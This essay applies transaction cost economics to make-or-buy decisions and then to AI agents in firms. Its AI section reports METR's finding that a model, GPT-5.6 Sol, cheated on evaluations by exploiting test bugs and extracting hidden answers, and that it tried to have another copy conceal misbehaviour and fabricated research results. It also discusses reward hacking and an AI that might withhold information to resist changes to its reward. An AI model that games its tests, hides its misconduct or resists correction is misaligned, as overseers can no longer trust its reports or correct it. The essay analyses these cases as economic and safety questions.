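The theory's most famous example, Benjamin Klein and colleagues' account of General Motors and Fisher Body, has held up less well than the statistical evidence. In 2000 Coase rejected almost all of the account. He pointed out that General Motors had already bought 60 per cent of Fisher Body's shares in 1919, when the two companies signed the contract. Fisher had also built new body plants close to General Motors' assembly plants before the merger, which doesn't look like the refusal to do so that Klein and colleagues described. Coase thought that a long-term contract could usually handle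 the threat of hold-up. General Motors never bought A. O. Smith, for example, even though the firm made car frames for it for decades with highly specialised equipment.

Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber, in *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), also found no hold-up in the historical record. They argued that General Motors merged with Fisher Body to coordinate body production with car assembly, to be sure of getting enough bodies, and to secure the Fisher brothers as executives.

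Benjamin Klein defended the hold-up story but changed parts of it. He replied that General Motors' 60 per cent shareholding hadn't given it full control, because a voting trust limited its say over Fisher Body until 1924. In his revised account, the contract worked reasonably well for several years and broke down only when demand for closed bodies rose far beyond what the parties had allowed for.

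The revised version is more plausible than the original and puts more weight on the unforeseen change in demand. But if an economist adjusts the story each time a historian corrects a fact and still reaches the same explanation, readers have less reason to count the story as a test. I suspect that several explanations fit this one merger.

The dispute also exposed a disagreement about specialised knowledge. Most accounts of Fisher Body focus on stamping machines, but General Motors may mainly have wanted the brothers' expertise, which it could not own even after a merger. Some economists think common ownership handles such knowledge no better than the market does, while others think the authority to give orders solves most of the problem. Monteverde and Teece's results favour the view that specialised knowledge leads firms to do work in-house, but they don't show that authority is the reason.

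### Does guarding against opportunism create it?

In *Bad for Practice* (1996), Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran argue that the theory does harm, because managers who learn it could produce the opportunism it describes. They separate opportunistic behaviour from the attitude behind it. Close supervision may stop an employee from cheating today, but it also shows the employee that the boss expects cheating. The employee becomes resentful and less committed, and starts to cheat wherever the supervisor can't see. The manager finds out, concludes that the suspicion was justified, and supervises more closely.

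Williamson replied the same year that a hazard is easier to deal with if people name it. He had advised managers to exchange credible commitments with partners, such as a deposit or an agreed arbitrator, and had never advised them to treat partners as cheats. These commitments let people cooperate without insulting each other or having to guess at each other's character.

The reply works better for contracts between firms than for supervision within them, and Ghoshal and Moran were mostly writing about supervision. Their mechanism has some experimental support. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one participant either impose a minimum contribution on another or leave the choice open. Many participants contributed less when the minimum was imposed, and they said they were reacting to distrust. This makes the first step of the spiral credible, though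 a laboratory game doesn't show that the whole spiral happens in firms.

None of this refutes the prediction about who does what. The founding tests measured features of components and contracts, not opportunism, so their results would be the same if contracts failed through honest misunderstanding.

### Firms may keep what they are good at

According to the main rival account, a firm does the work it knows how to do. Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander set it out in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology* (1992). They argued that much useful knowledge is hard to write down, and that people who share a vocabulary and habits of working together pass it on more easily than strangers do. That would give firms a reason to exist even if nobody cheated.

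Gordon Walker and David Weber found similar evidence in a 1984 study of 60 make-or-buy decisions at a division of an American car manufacturer. The best predictor was whether the division or the supplier could produce the part more cheaply. Competition among suppliers and uncertainty about volume had only small effects.

Walker (2020), in *Make or Buy Decisions and Investments*, argues that specialising for one buyer may make a supplier better at the job in ways unrelated to scale, which Williamson's model leaves out. In the model, a specialised supplier can't sell the same output to others, so it loses economies of scale and its cost advantage shrinks. But a payroll company that has spent five years on one factory's bonus scheme may be much faster at it than any clerk the factory could hire. Greater specificity would then make the factory more dependent on the company and also give the factory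 a better reason to stay.

In *Vertical Integration in the Early American Automobile Industry*, Langlois and Robertson (1989) concluded that no single theory always fits. They gave weight to the age of the industry, demand and economies of scale, and thought that "dynamic" transaction costs explained more than asset specificity. Dynamic transaction costs are the costs of persuading, teaching and coordinating outsiders during a period of change. Early car makers bought most of their parts from existing machine shops. When Ford developed new mass production methods, its suppliers didn't know how to use them, and it was easier for Ford to make the parts itself than to teach the suppliers. Langlois and Robertson describe how the boundaries of firms moved as capabilities inside and outside them changed.

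Transaction cost economics and the capabilities account often predict the same thing, so the studies so far have trouble separating them. Their predictions differ for a factory that has a very unusual bonus scheme and nobody who understands payroll. Transaction cost economics predicts that the factory will bring payroll in-house, while the capabilities account predicts that it will keep buying the service until it has learned how to do the work. Carter and Hodgson (2006), in *The impact of empirical tests of transaction cost economics on the debate*, examined the most prominent tests and judged that much of the evidence is open to rival explanations.

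Williamson's side has conceded some of this. Tadelis and Williamson say they don't regard the theory as an all-purpose account of firms and markets, and they welcome rival theories with a stated scope and predictions that could fail. Joskow says more bluntly in *Vertical Integration* (2003) that there will never be one unified theory of the subject.

### The costs nobody sees

Firms choose their arrangements, so researchers see the cost of what a firm chose but not the cost of what it turned down. Comparing firms that chose differently can therefore mislead, as the payroll figures from the start of this report show. Suppose one factory has the stable bonus scheme and buys its payroll for £40,000, while another has the changing scheme and does the work in-house for £51,000. Comparing the two suggests that buying saves £11,000, but the second factory would lose £4,000 a year by switching.

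Scott Masten, James Meehan and Edward Snyder addressed this problem in *The Costs of Organization* (1991), with data on several dozen jobs at a naval shipyard. They observed that a make-or-buy choice reveals only how the costs of the two options compare. Suppose that a one-point rise in some feature of a job adds *h* hours to the time needed to manage it in-house and *m* hours to the time needed to manage it through a contract. If jobs with more of the feature tend to stay in-house, the firm's choices can show that *m* − *h* is positive, but not why. A gap of 4 hours could mean that managing the contract takes 5 hours more and managing in-house takes 1 hour more, as Williamson would expect. It could equally mean that managing the contract takes 1 hour more and managing in-house takes 3 hours less, which sounds more like a firm that is good at the work.

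To tell these apart, Masten, Meehan and Snyder collected estimates of the hours that managers spent organising the jobs the shipyard did itself. The yard kept those jobs partly because they were easy to manage, so the statistical method has to correct for an unrepresentative sample. They could then work out *m* from the estimate of *h* and the pattern of choices.

Workers assemble a ship in a set order, so a subcontractor who is late with one job leaves other crews idle. The shipyard tended to keep the jobs where delay would do the most damage, which supports the theory's prediction about timing, or temporal specificity. Some other features of a job also affected whether the yard kept it, but at least part of that effect came from cheaper management in-house, and would have been put down to the hazards of contracting in earlier studies. The estimates come from one shipyard, and managers'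 hours are only part of the cost of running work in-house, but few studies get closer to measuring the costs the theory is about.

Specificity can be a result of the decision to make a part as well as a cause of it, because a firm that already makes a part has little reason to keep its design standard. Make-or-buy decisions also affect one another. Developing one car involves hundreds of them, and a company that makes its own engine has better reasons to make the parts that must fit it. Counting these decisions as hundreds of separate tests therefore overstates the amount of independent evidence.

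Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, reviewed studies of both the causes and the effects of integration. They looked at effects on prices, quantities, investment and profits, partly because economists had long suspected firms of merging with suppliers to gain monopoly power. They concluded that in most circumstances the integration decisions that are profitable for firms are also good for consumers. This is some evidence that firms don't choose their arrangements at random or mainly at their customers' expense. It isn't evidence about safety, because those four measures can miss harm to people outside the exchange.

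## Is giving a task to an AI agent making it or buying it?

Giving a task to an AI agent is partly making and partly buying. When a factory gives its payroll to an agent, the payroll manager directs the agent much as she would a clerk, and the factory pays the agent's supplier much as it would an outside payroll company. Transaction cost economics covers both relationships, but its assumptions don't hold equally well in each.

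The nearest human parallel to an AI agent is a temporary worker from an agency. The client directs the temp's daily work, and the agency sends the bill. But when an AI vendor updates its model, it does something close to replacing every temp at thousands of clients overnight, which an agency can't do.

### Orders from the manager, a bill from the vendor

The arrangement between the manager and the agent looks like hierarchy. She can change the instructions at any time without negotiating a price, and the agent has no profits of its own to protect when she does. If they "disagree", no court will hear the case, because the agent isn't a party to any contract. Her authority over the agent goes further than an employer's authority over Coase's workman, who obeys only within limits and can resign.

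The manager also loses some of the usual ways of influencing a worker. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of how AI agents could change markets, point out that agents don't benefit from money. A bonus therefore won't improve an agent's work. Dismissing the agent also achieves little, since another copy of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. The manager can still change the instructions, restrict which systems the agent can reach, and check the output.

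The relationship with the vendor is an ordinary purchase. A small customer accepts the vendor's standard terms, which is close to Williamson's market mode. A large one may get a long contract with safeguards, which is a hybrid. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company typically uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure they keep to its terms. Either side can go to court, and the vendor has its own profits and plans to pursue.

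Many firms buy their agents through an intermediary rather than from the model's developer. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish companies that build their own models from companies that adapt someone else's for a particular use. If the factory buys its agent from a payroll software company that rents a model from OpenAI, the factory has a contract with the software company but not with OpenAI. A firm can also run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files for anyone to use, on its own machines. That is much closer to making than buying, though the firm still depends on someone else for the next version.

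### Do agents cheat?

Bounded rationality limits both relationships. The manager can't foresee every case. With an agent, Shahidi and colleagues write, this can mean that she is unable to state fully what she wants, or that the agent misinterprets what she did state. They expect more trouble where people care about many things. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about schools, commuting, noise, light and much else. The contract with the vendor has gaps too, because a subscription signed in January can't specify how a model released in June will handle the factory's payslips.

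Opportunism is harder to place, because it combines self-interest with guile. There is fairly good evidence of something like guile. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR counted it as cheating when the model did better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task ruled out. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same surrounding software. In one task, Sol put code into its interim submissions that exposed information about METR's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

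METR's main measurement was Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Because of the cheating, METR doesn't consider any of its estimates robust. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

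In other incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, as R&D World reported.

It is less clear whether self-interest is behind this. A high score gives the agent nothing it can keep. A plausible explanation is that developers train models by rewarding success on tasks, which strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the task's author would have forbidden. If that is right, the agent is breaking the spirit of its instructions without acting out of self-interest.

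The result is the same for a manager who relied on a general instruction to behave sensibly, but the remedies differ. The payroll company in the earlier example stayed honest because it stood to lose £5,000 a year in future business. An agent has no future business to lose, so that threat can only restrain the vendor. A vendor whose agents become known for cheating will lose customers, which gives it a reason to train them not to cheat. But one factory's wrong payslips probably won't damage the vendor's reputation enough to matter.

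METR's result may not hold for every job the model is given. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. It also ran its tests on software tasks with hidden scoring, which offer incentives to cheat that a payroll run may not. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

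METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have become better at avoiding detection. A manager who judges an agent by its record has the same problem, because a clean record can mean either good work or undetected bad work.

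### Does the theory need agents to be opportunistic?

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs suggest in *Transformative AI and Firms* that opportunism would arguably become less relevant if machines did most of the economy's transactions, and that economists would then have to reconsider Williamson's theory. They make the point in passing, while discussing a future in which AI surpasses people in most intellectual work. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when they published the paper, though they state that it doesn't represent the company's view. The evidence on Sol gives some reason to doubt that opportunism will fade on its own.

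Even if AI agents never acted opportunistically, transaction costs would remain. Critics of Williamson have long pointed out that contracts also fail through honest misunderstanding, and agents often misunderstand. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls the resulting cost "contextual transaction cost", the cost of making a task's context usable when it passes from one agent to another, or from an agent to a person.

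Suppose the factory uses one agent to summarize the week's changes to the bonus scheme and another to calculate the pay. In shortening the document, the first agent leaves out a footnote that excludes apprentices. The second treats the summary as complete, so thirty apprentices receive a bonus they weren't entitled to, even though neither agent cheated.

Liu calculates the cost of each such step as a weighted sum:

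cost of a step = w₁ × (text processed and time taken) + w₂ × (handoff) + w₃ × (information lost in shortening) + w₄ × (drift in meaning) + w₅ × (checking) + w₆ × (oversight)

The cost of the whole task is the sum of the costs of its steps. Using several agents is worthwhile only when the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diverse approaches and mutual checking exceed these costs, the extra computing and the extra risk combined. Classic transaction cost economics has the same structure, but its costs come mainly from search, bargaining and enforcement, while the costs here come mainly from moving information.

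Liu tested the idea on 8,000 simulated tasks and on real language models doing software repair, legal review and other jobs. Arrangements that copied human organisations, with many handoffs and committees, often did worse than those in which the agents shared one record of the work. The formula doesn't supply the weights, and the simulation partly reflects Liu's assumptions. Liu presents the results as evidence about a mechanism, not as a description of AI systems in general.

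So the theory doesn't need to assume opportunism here, because adapting the work is costly even when all the errors are innocent. But whether errors are innocent or opportunistic still matters for safety. Innocent errors can fall anywhere, so checking a random sample of payslips will find them in proportion to how often they occur. If the agent's behaviour exploits whatever the check overlooks, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the sample can't reveal.

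### Leaving the agent alone until something happens

Tadelis and Williamson ruled out selective intervention because it depends on four promises that nobody can enforce. They were writing about people. What follows extends their argument to AI agents, an inference that nobody appears to have tested.

The new owner promises to leave the unit its profits and to share the gains from any intervention. An agent has no claim to profits, so the factory doesn't need to make either promise. The unit's managers promise to look after equipment they no longer own. An agent can damage files and accounts, but it has no bonus to gain by wearing out a machine.

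The remaining promise is to interfere only when it is worthwhile, which a payroll manager may break because she wants to look busy. Her meddling takes up her time and may introduce mistakes. It would also discourage the people running a human payroll unit, but an agent works no less hard afterwards.

*Coase vs. Claude and The Future of the Firm* (2026), an essay from the Swiss business school IMD, shows how much a firm has to do to get a similar result with people. The Chinese appliance maker Haier divided more than 80,000 employees into over 4,000 small units. Each unit has its own profit and loss account and makes its own key decisions, and its members' pay depends on the value they create for customers. Revenue at GE Appliances reportedly more than doubled under this system after Haier bought it. This is one successful company, and it is unclear from the essay how much of the growth came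 from the system, but the case suggests that firms can partly achieve this result even with people.

An agent also doesn't need a share of the profits to do good work. Shahidi and colleagues note that the quality of its work may depend on how much computing power the buyer pays for, so the price could rise with the stakes. The factory could then buy more computing power for the December payroll, which includes annual bonuses, and less for an ordinary month.

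If this is right, a firm could combine low production costs with low adaptation costs, which Tadelis and Williamson's model rules out. In their numerical example, this combination would beat both market and hierarchy, but that assumes someone notices when to step in, at no cost.

Somebody has to notice problems, and people have limited time. Chatterji and colleagues describe a line of research in which organisations exist largely to protect their experts' time. Workers handle the routine cases and pass up the ones they can't solve, which is called management by exception. In 1924, Alfred Sloan of General Motors said of his own job, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

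A supervisor's attention can limit how many cases an agent handles. Suppose a payroll supervisor has 30 hours a week for exceptions and each takes 15 minutes, so she can handle 120. If the agent refers 4 per cent of cases to her, she can cover 3,000 cases a week. A second agent wouldn't raise that limit, because she would have no time to read the exceptions it sent her.

The factory could instead tell the agent to refer only 2 per cent of cases, so that she covers 6,000 a week. Suppose the agent gets 1 per cent of all cases wrong. At the higher referral rate, it makes 30 errors a week and refers four-fifths of them, so 6 get through. At the lower rate, it makes 60 errors and refers only half, so 30 get through. Undetected errors rise fivefold while the number of cases only doubles.

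These numbers depend on how well the agent picks out its own doubtful cases. Shahidi and colleagues treat this as a central problem in designing agents, which need to act alone in some situations and defer to a person in others. A human clerk who is out of her depth usually senses it, and may fear the consequences of guessing. An agent can produce a confident wrong payslip as easily as a right one. Selective intervention also gives people less control than deciding each consequential step themselves, so it is safe only if the cases nobody checks are safe.

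### What the agent has to learn about the firm

Asset specificity also appears in both relationships. Between the manager and the agent, the specific asset is mostly knowledge of one organisation. A clerk who has worked at the factory for two years knows that the night shift's hours arrive late, that one foreman always rounds up, and that "standard bonus" means something different in the paint shop. A new agent lacks this knowledge until someone supplies it.

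Chatterji and colleagues expect workers who can add this kind of context to become particularly valuable as general AI takes on more tasks. They call such expertise a form of capital for the employer, though the employer can't easily separate it from the employee. When every firm can rent the same capable model, a firm's advantage may depend on what it can tell the model about its own business.

A firm can't own what is in an employee's head, but if a payroll clerk's knowledge is written down as a twenty-page set of instructions, the factory owns the instructions and can copy them and give them to any agent or new clerk. The clerk can no longer use that knowledge to demand a raise. This suggests that agents could reduce the specificity that comes from knowledge only particular employees have.

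But the clerk can foresee this, as the publisher's printer foresaw hold-up, and may leave out the parts that make her hard to replace. She also may not be able to write it all down. Chatterji and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. They argue that AI loosens this constraint, because machine learning can pick up patterns from examples even if nobody has put those patterns into words. A factory with ten years of corrected payslips might therefore pass on some of the clerk's judgement without her help, but a factory whose clerk fixed problems over the phone has no such record.

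### What ties a buyer to one vendor

The factory can choose among many AI vendors before it signs a contract, but afterwards some of what it has built will work only with the vendor it chose. This is Williamson's fundamental transformation again, and its strength depends on what the factory has built.

The written instructions are easy to move, but the factory has tuned them by trial and error to one model. Since wording affects behaviour, as METR found with cheating, they may work less well with another. The factory can move the agent's memory, the notes it keeps from past tasks, only if the vendor allows the factory to export it. The factory may also have to rebuild the connections to the time clocks and the bank. Keeping test cases makes it less dependent on the vendor. With a year of old payroll runs and their known correct results, it can try out a rival in an afternoon.

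Suppose switching to a rival vendor would cost the factory £9,000, and the factory would then stay with the rival for three years. Ignoring interest, the present vendor can charge up to £3,000 a year more than the rival before switching saves the factory money. If the factory keeps its instructions, notes and tests in its own files, switching might cost only £3,000, and the present vendor could then charge only £1,000 a year more.

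Shahidi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user across many sites, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which belong to the platform the user is visiting. The platform's agent is easier to set up and has better access to the platform's data, but it is harder to take elsewhere and may steer the user towards whatever benefits the platform. If the factory's payroll software comes with its own agent, the factory can't be sure the agent will recommend a competitor's cheaper pension service.

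Vendors also retire old models. When that happens, a firm has to rerun its tests and perhaps rewrite its instructions, even if it was happy with the old model. Good tests let it do this quickly. Without them, it may not find out that the new model handles payroll differently until employees are paid.

Agents could also make some suppliers easier to leave, because they can do much of the tedious work of moving data between systems. The IMD essay reports that software and services stocks lost roughly $830 billion in value over six trading days in early February 2026, and attributes the fall to investors realising that agents could remove the barriers that stop customers from switching. The fall reflects what investors feared, and customers may find switching harder than investors assumed.

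Chatterji and colleagues also worry that if a few firms control the most capable AI, those firms can charge more to everyone who builds on it. This is market power, which differs from hold-up because it affects new customers as much as captive ones. Keeping one's own files and tests protects against hold-up but does little about a shortage of vendors.

### When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed Elon Musk's AI firm xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then.

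OpenAI said it was cancelling because Musk's companies had broken its contracts before and it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract permitted. This partly fits Williamson's theory, since a supplier feared opportunism and had written a safeguard into its contract in advance. But the notice gives only OpenAI's side, and OpenAI also sells a coding tool that competes with Cursor.

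According to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI extended the deadline on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build and adds its most capable one, Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement also includes stronger protections on how customers can use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

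This resembles hold-up in that OpenAI threatened to leave and got better terms. But Cursor had other suppliers and a new owner with its own models, so it depended on OpenAI less than a firm with a single vendor would. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices.

Nobody outside the two companies knows why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch, which it notes are unconfirmed. For example, OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, or SpaceX may have hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI.

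*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, argued in September that the episode would push the industry to combine models and coding tools more tightly. Transaction cost economics would predict the same if tool makers came to fear losing their suppliers. But the two companies settled the matter in December with a new contract, which weakens the argument and fits Coase's view that contracts can often handle this threat without a merger.

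The case is more worrying for customers further down the chain, such as the developers who relied on OpenAI's models through Cursor and had no part in the dispute. European law offered them little help, because the European Union's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers only when the customer chooses to leave, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). A factory that gets its payroll agent through a software company could lose it in the same way if somebody bought the software company.

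### Will cheap agents make firms outsource more?

Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents might very cheaply learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance. Coase used the costs of these tasks to explain why firms exist. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, though they don't estimate how large. The IMD essay goes further and predicts that work will break into smaller pieces and spread across networks of firms, though large companies won't disappear.

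Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* illustrates both making and buying with the example of payroll. In 1937, he writes, a factory that wanted an outside payroll company had to search the phone book, ask around about reputations and have someone visit to collect the hours, so it was easier to use its own payroll division. By 2007 the internet had made the outside company easy to find and deal with. He cites a 2023 study by Bergeaud and colleagues of the spread of broadband across France in the 2000s. Firms that got a connection spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations.

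Smith doubts the common assumption that AI will work like a more powerful internet, because AI also produces information. An AI system can invent a payroll company, build its website and write its reviews, and the fake company can then disappear with the wages. Buyers may need an expensive AI system of their own to detect such fakes, so the cost of finding a trustworthy supplier could rise. He notes that foreign sellers already use AI-generated pictures and invented histories to pose as family-run British shops.

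His other argument applies even without fraud. A human supplier's skills and character stay roughly the same from one month to the next, so past dealings are a good guide to future ones, but AI agents are less consistent. If he is right, a good record with an outside agent is worth less than a good record with an outside accountant, and the threat of losing repeat business is a weaker safeguard.

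Coase saw the same ambiguity in the telephone. The payroll example shows how the result can go either way. In the factory with the constantly changing bonus scheme, buying payroll cost £55,000 a year, including £25,000 for dealing with the payroll company. Doing it in-house cost £51,000, including £6,000 for supervision. Suppose agents halve the cost of dealing with the company and the cost of supervision. Buying would then be cheaper, at £42,500 against £48,000 in-house. But if agents also cut the cost of the work itself, from £45,000 to £30,000 in-house and from £30,000 to £25,000 at the payroll company, which was already efficient, doing it in-house would be cheaper, at £33,000 against £37,500.

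| | Buying payroll | Doing it in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents | £55,000 | £51,000 |
| Agents halve the cost of managing the arrangement | £42,500 | £48,000 |
| Agents also make the work itself cheaper | £37,500 | £33,000 |

In the second row, the factory should outsource payroll, because the cost of dealing with an outsider starts out larger and falls by more. In the third row, it should bring payroll back in-house, because an agent gives it some of the tax expertise it used to get only from a specialist. The outcome depends on whether agents are better at managing suppliers or at replacing them, which no study of the internet can settle.

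Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A factory that replaces its payroll company with an AI agent still pays an outside firm for a service. An economist who measures purchased services might record no change in outsourcing, while one who looks at who directs the work would count payroll as brought back in-house.

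## What happens when the instructions cannot foresee everything?

Whether the factory runs its own payroll agent or pays a company that runs one, something will eventually happen that the instructions don't cover. For human work, transaction cost economics predicts that a firm will tend to keep such jobs in-house, where a manager can change the plan without renegotiating a contract. Tadelis and Williamson call such changes "unprogrammed" adaptations. Economists have looked for this tendency in airline schedules and international trade.

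### Storms and landing slots

Large American airlines, known as majors, fly the long routes themselves and leave many short ones to regional airlines, which fly smaller planes under the major's name. Majors own a few of these regionals, but most are independent. *What Does Governance Do?* (Forbes, Gil and Zanarone, 2025) describes the usual contract. The major sets the schedule, sells the tickets, buys the fuel and keeps the revenue. It pays the regional a flat fee for each flight, plus bonuses for punctuality.

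This works until bad weather leads the Federal Aviation Administration to cut the number of landings an airport may accept, which happens on almost three quarters of winter days at the more congested airports. The major airline would then like to cancel a small regional flight and give its landing slot to a large jet full of connecting passengers. If it owns the regional airline, it can do so. An independent regional has to agree to the swap under severe time pressure, and it has little reason to, because it pays for the displaced crew while the major gets the benefit. The contract can't list the swaps in advance because nobody knows which flights a storm will hit.

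Forbes and Lederman (2009), in *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry*, compared routes between pairs of cities. They found that a major airline was more likely to use a regional airline it owned where the weather was bad, and where the route was more tightly connected to the rest of its network, so that a poor decision would do more damage. However, according to *The Value of Relational Adaptation in Outsourcing*, independent regionals have much lower labour costs because few of their staff belong to unions.

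In 2010 the same two economists studied whether owning regionals makes majors more punctual. They compared the delays and cancellations of the majors' own flights at the same airport on the same day. Majors that owned their regionals there did better than majors that relied on independents, and the gap widened in bad weather. This fits the explanation about slots well, because control over the small flights should make the large ones more punctual.

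Ownership changes more than control over slots. Forbes and colleagues compared flights that one major airline sold on the same route, some operated by its own employees and others by an outside regional airline. The major had the same power to shuffle slots on that route for both, so the researchers attribute any difference to how each employer supervises its pilots and crew. Flights run by the major's own employees were about seven minutes less late on average, and the advantage grew in bad weather. But outsourced flights did about as well when the regional had a valuable long-term relationship with the major. Airlines choose which flights to outsource, so some of the seven minutes may come from differences between flights that the comparison missed.

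A valuable relationship can't discipline an AI agent in the same way, because the agent has no future business to lose.

### Routine work and imports

Weather is an unusually visible kind of surprise. Costinot, Oldenski and Rauch (2011), in *Adaptation and the Boundary of Multinational Firms*, looked for the same pattern across the whole of American manufacturing trade. In their model, the labour a task takes is

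labour = α + (1 − μ) × β

where μ is the probability that the task goes routinely, α is the labour it always takes, and β is the extra labour when a problem comes up that the contract didn't specify. They assume that an outside supplier has a lower α and a higher β than a unit of the same firm.

In an invented example, a payroll company needs 20 hours for a normal payroll run and 40 more if something odd happens, while a factory's own staff need 26 hours and 16 more. If one run in ten has a problem, the company averages 24 hours and the staff average 27.6, so the factory should hire the company. If half the runs have problems, the averages are 40 and 34, and the factory should do the work itself. The averages are equal when one run in four has a problem.

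To test the idea, Costinot and colleagues measured how routine each industry's work is. They used a US government database that rates about 800 occupations on the importance of "making decisions and solving problems", and averaged the ratings over the occupations that each of 77 industries employs. They then compared these averages with customs records for 2000 to 2006, which show how much of each industry's imports came from related companies, such as foreign subsidiaries, and how much from unrelated ones.

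The simplest test compares two industries importing from the same country to see whether the less routine one buys more from related companies. In 2006 it did so in 57 per cent of 141,419 comparisons, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. The rate ranged from 38 per cent for Cambodia to 68 per cent for Singapore. After allowing for capital, skill, research spending, specificity and other influences, the most cautious estimate was that an industry one standard deviation less routine had a share of related-company imports 0.08 standard deviations higher. That moves about 2 per cent of import value inside the firm. Research spending had roughly twice that effect.

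Costinot and colleagues call these results strongly supportive. The direction is consistent, but the effect is small and the measures are rough. The customs data treat two companies as related if one owns just 6 per cent of the other, and the job ratings describe American workers, who may do quite different work from those in the Vietnamese factory that made the goods. The trade evidence gives me reason to expect unpredictable work to stay inside firms somewhat more often, but I think the airline evidence better explains why.

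### An instruction is an incomplete contract

The same problem comes up when a person tells an AI system what to do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the reward function, the formula that gives a learning system points for what it does. A perfect reward function would give the right score for every action in every situation. In economic terms, it would be a complete contract, which nobody can write.

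In one example of a bad reward, OpenAI trained a system to collect points in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such failures are routine and predictable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers can't think of everything, and planning for more cases takes time and money. Some things they care about are hard to turn into a signal the system can learn from, just as some broken promises are hard to prove in court. Gaps can also be deliberate. Two firms may sign a loose contract because they expect to know more next year and renegotiate, and a designer may release a system with a rough reward and plan to improve it.

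Renegotiation between people assumes that both sides are willing to take part. Once an AI system is working towards one reward, a change to that reward counts as a loss by its own measure, so a sufficiently capable system might withhold information to prevent the change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield associate this possibility with very advanced AI and separate it from a milder problem that arises now. Whenever the stated reward differs from what people want, the system does well by its own measure at their expense, without plotting.

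Human contracts have gaps too, and most don't end in disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. The text doesn't mention rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop, yet both parties know roughly what they'd owe each other, because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's central argument is that an AI system needs some way to fill gaps from this shared background, as people do.

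Suppose a factory's managing director says that this month's payroll must come in under £400,000. A clerk who sees that it will come to £412,000 tells him, rather than holding back six people's wages until the first of next month, although that would meet the instruction exactly.

Since 2018, agents have gained a good deal of the missing background. An agent built around a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about law and common decency, and if the managing director asked it whether a firm may pay people late to meet a budget, it would very probably answer no. It still won't know what people at this particular factory treat as obvious unless somebody tells it. A clerk who breaks an unwritten rule also has to face her colleagues, her boss and possibly a tribunal, while an agent faces none of them. Even when an agent knows a rule, it may not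 follow it. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used methods that the tasks had ruled out in writing.

A manager who knows her instructions will have gaps can make them more detailed, have the agent stop and ask when it reaches a gap, or allow it only reversible actions. Most arrangements combine all three.

### Writing fuller instructions

Software developers have gone furthest with this, because much of their work is turning vague requests into exact ones. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) treats a program's specification, the document that sets out what it must do, as the contract that governs an AI system writing the code. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, has the developer describe the goal in ordinary language, checks the description for contradictions, breaks it into small tasks, and only then produces code. Another method turns the description into automatic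 tests. Its developer reports that these tests caught 86 to 100 per cent of the faults he planted.

That is a high figure, but it measures how well the tests enforce what somebody described, and a test can't check for a situation nobody thought of. Farrag also points out that the same request can produce different code each time, so a gap the system filled sensibly in March may reappear in another form in April.

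Farrag concludes that the reliability of AI-written software is limited more by how carefully it is specified than by the models' ability. The evidence is a single-author review of 67 sources and an illustrative four-month pilot with three teams, so this is a plausible conjecture. Transaction cost economics also gives a reason to doubt it, because it predicts that people who face frequent and varied surprises will rely on someone's authority rather than on a longer contract.

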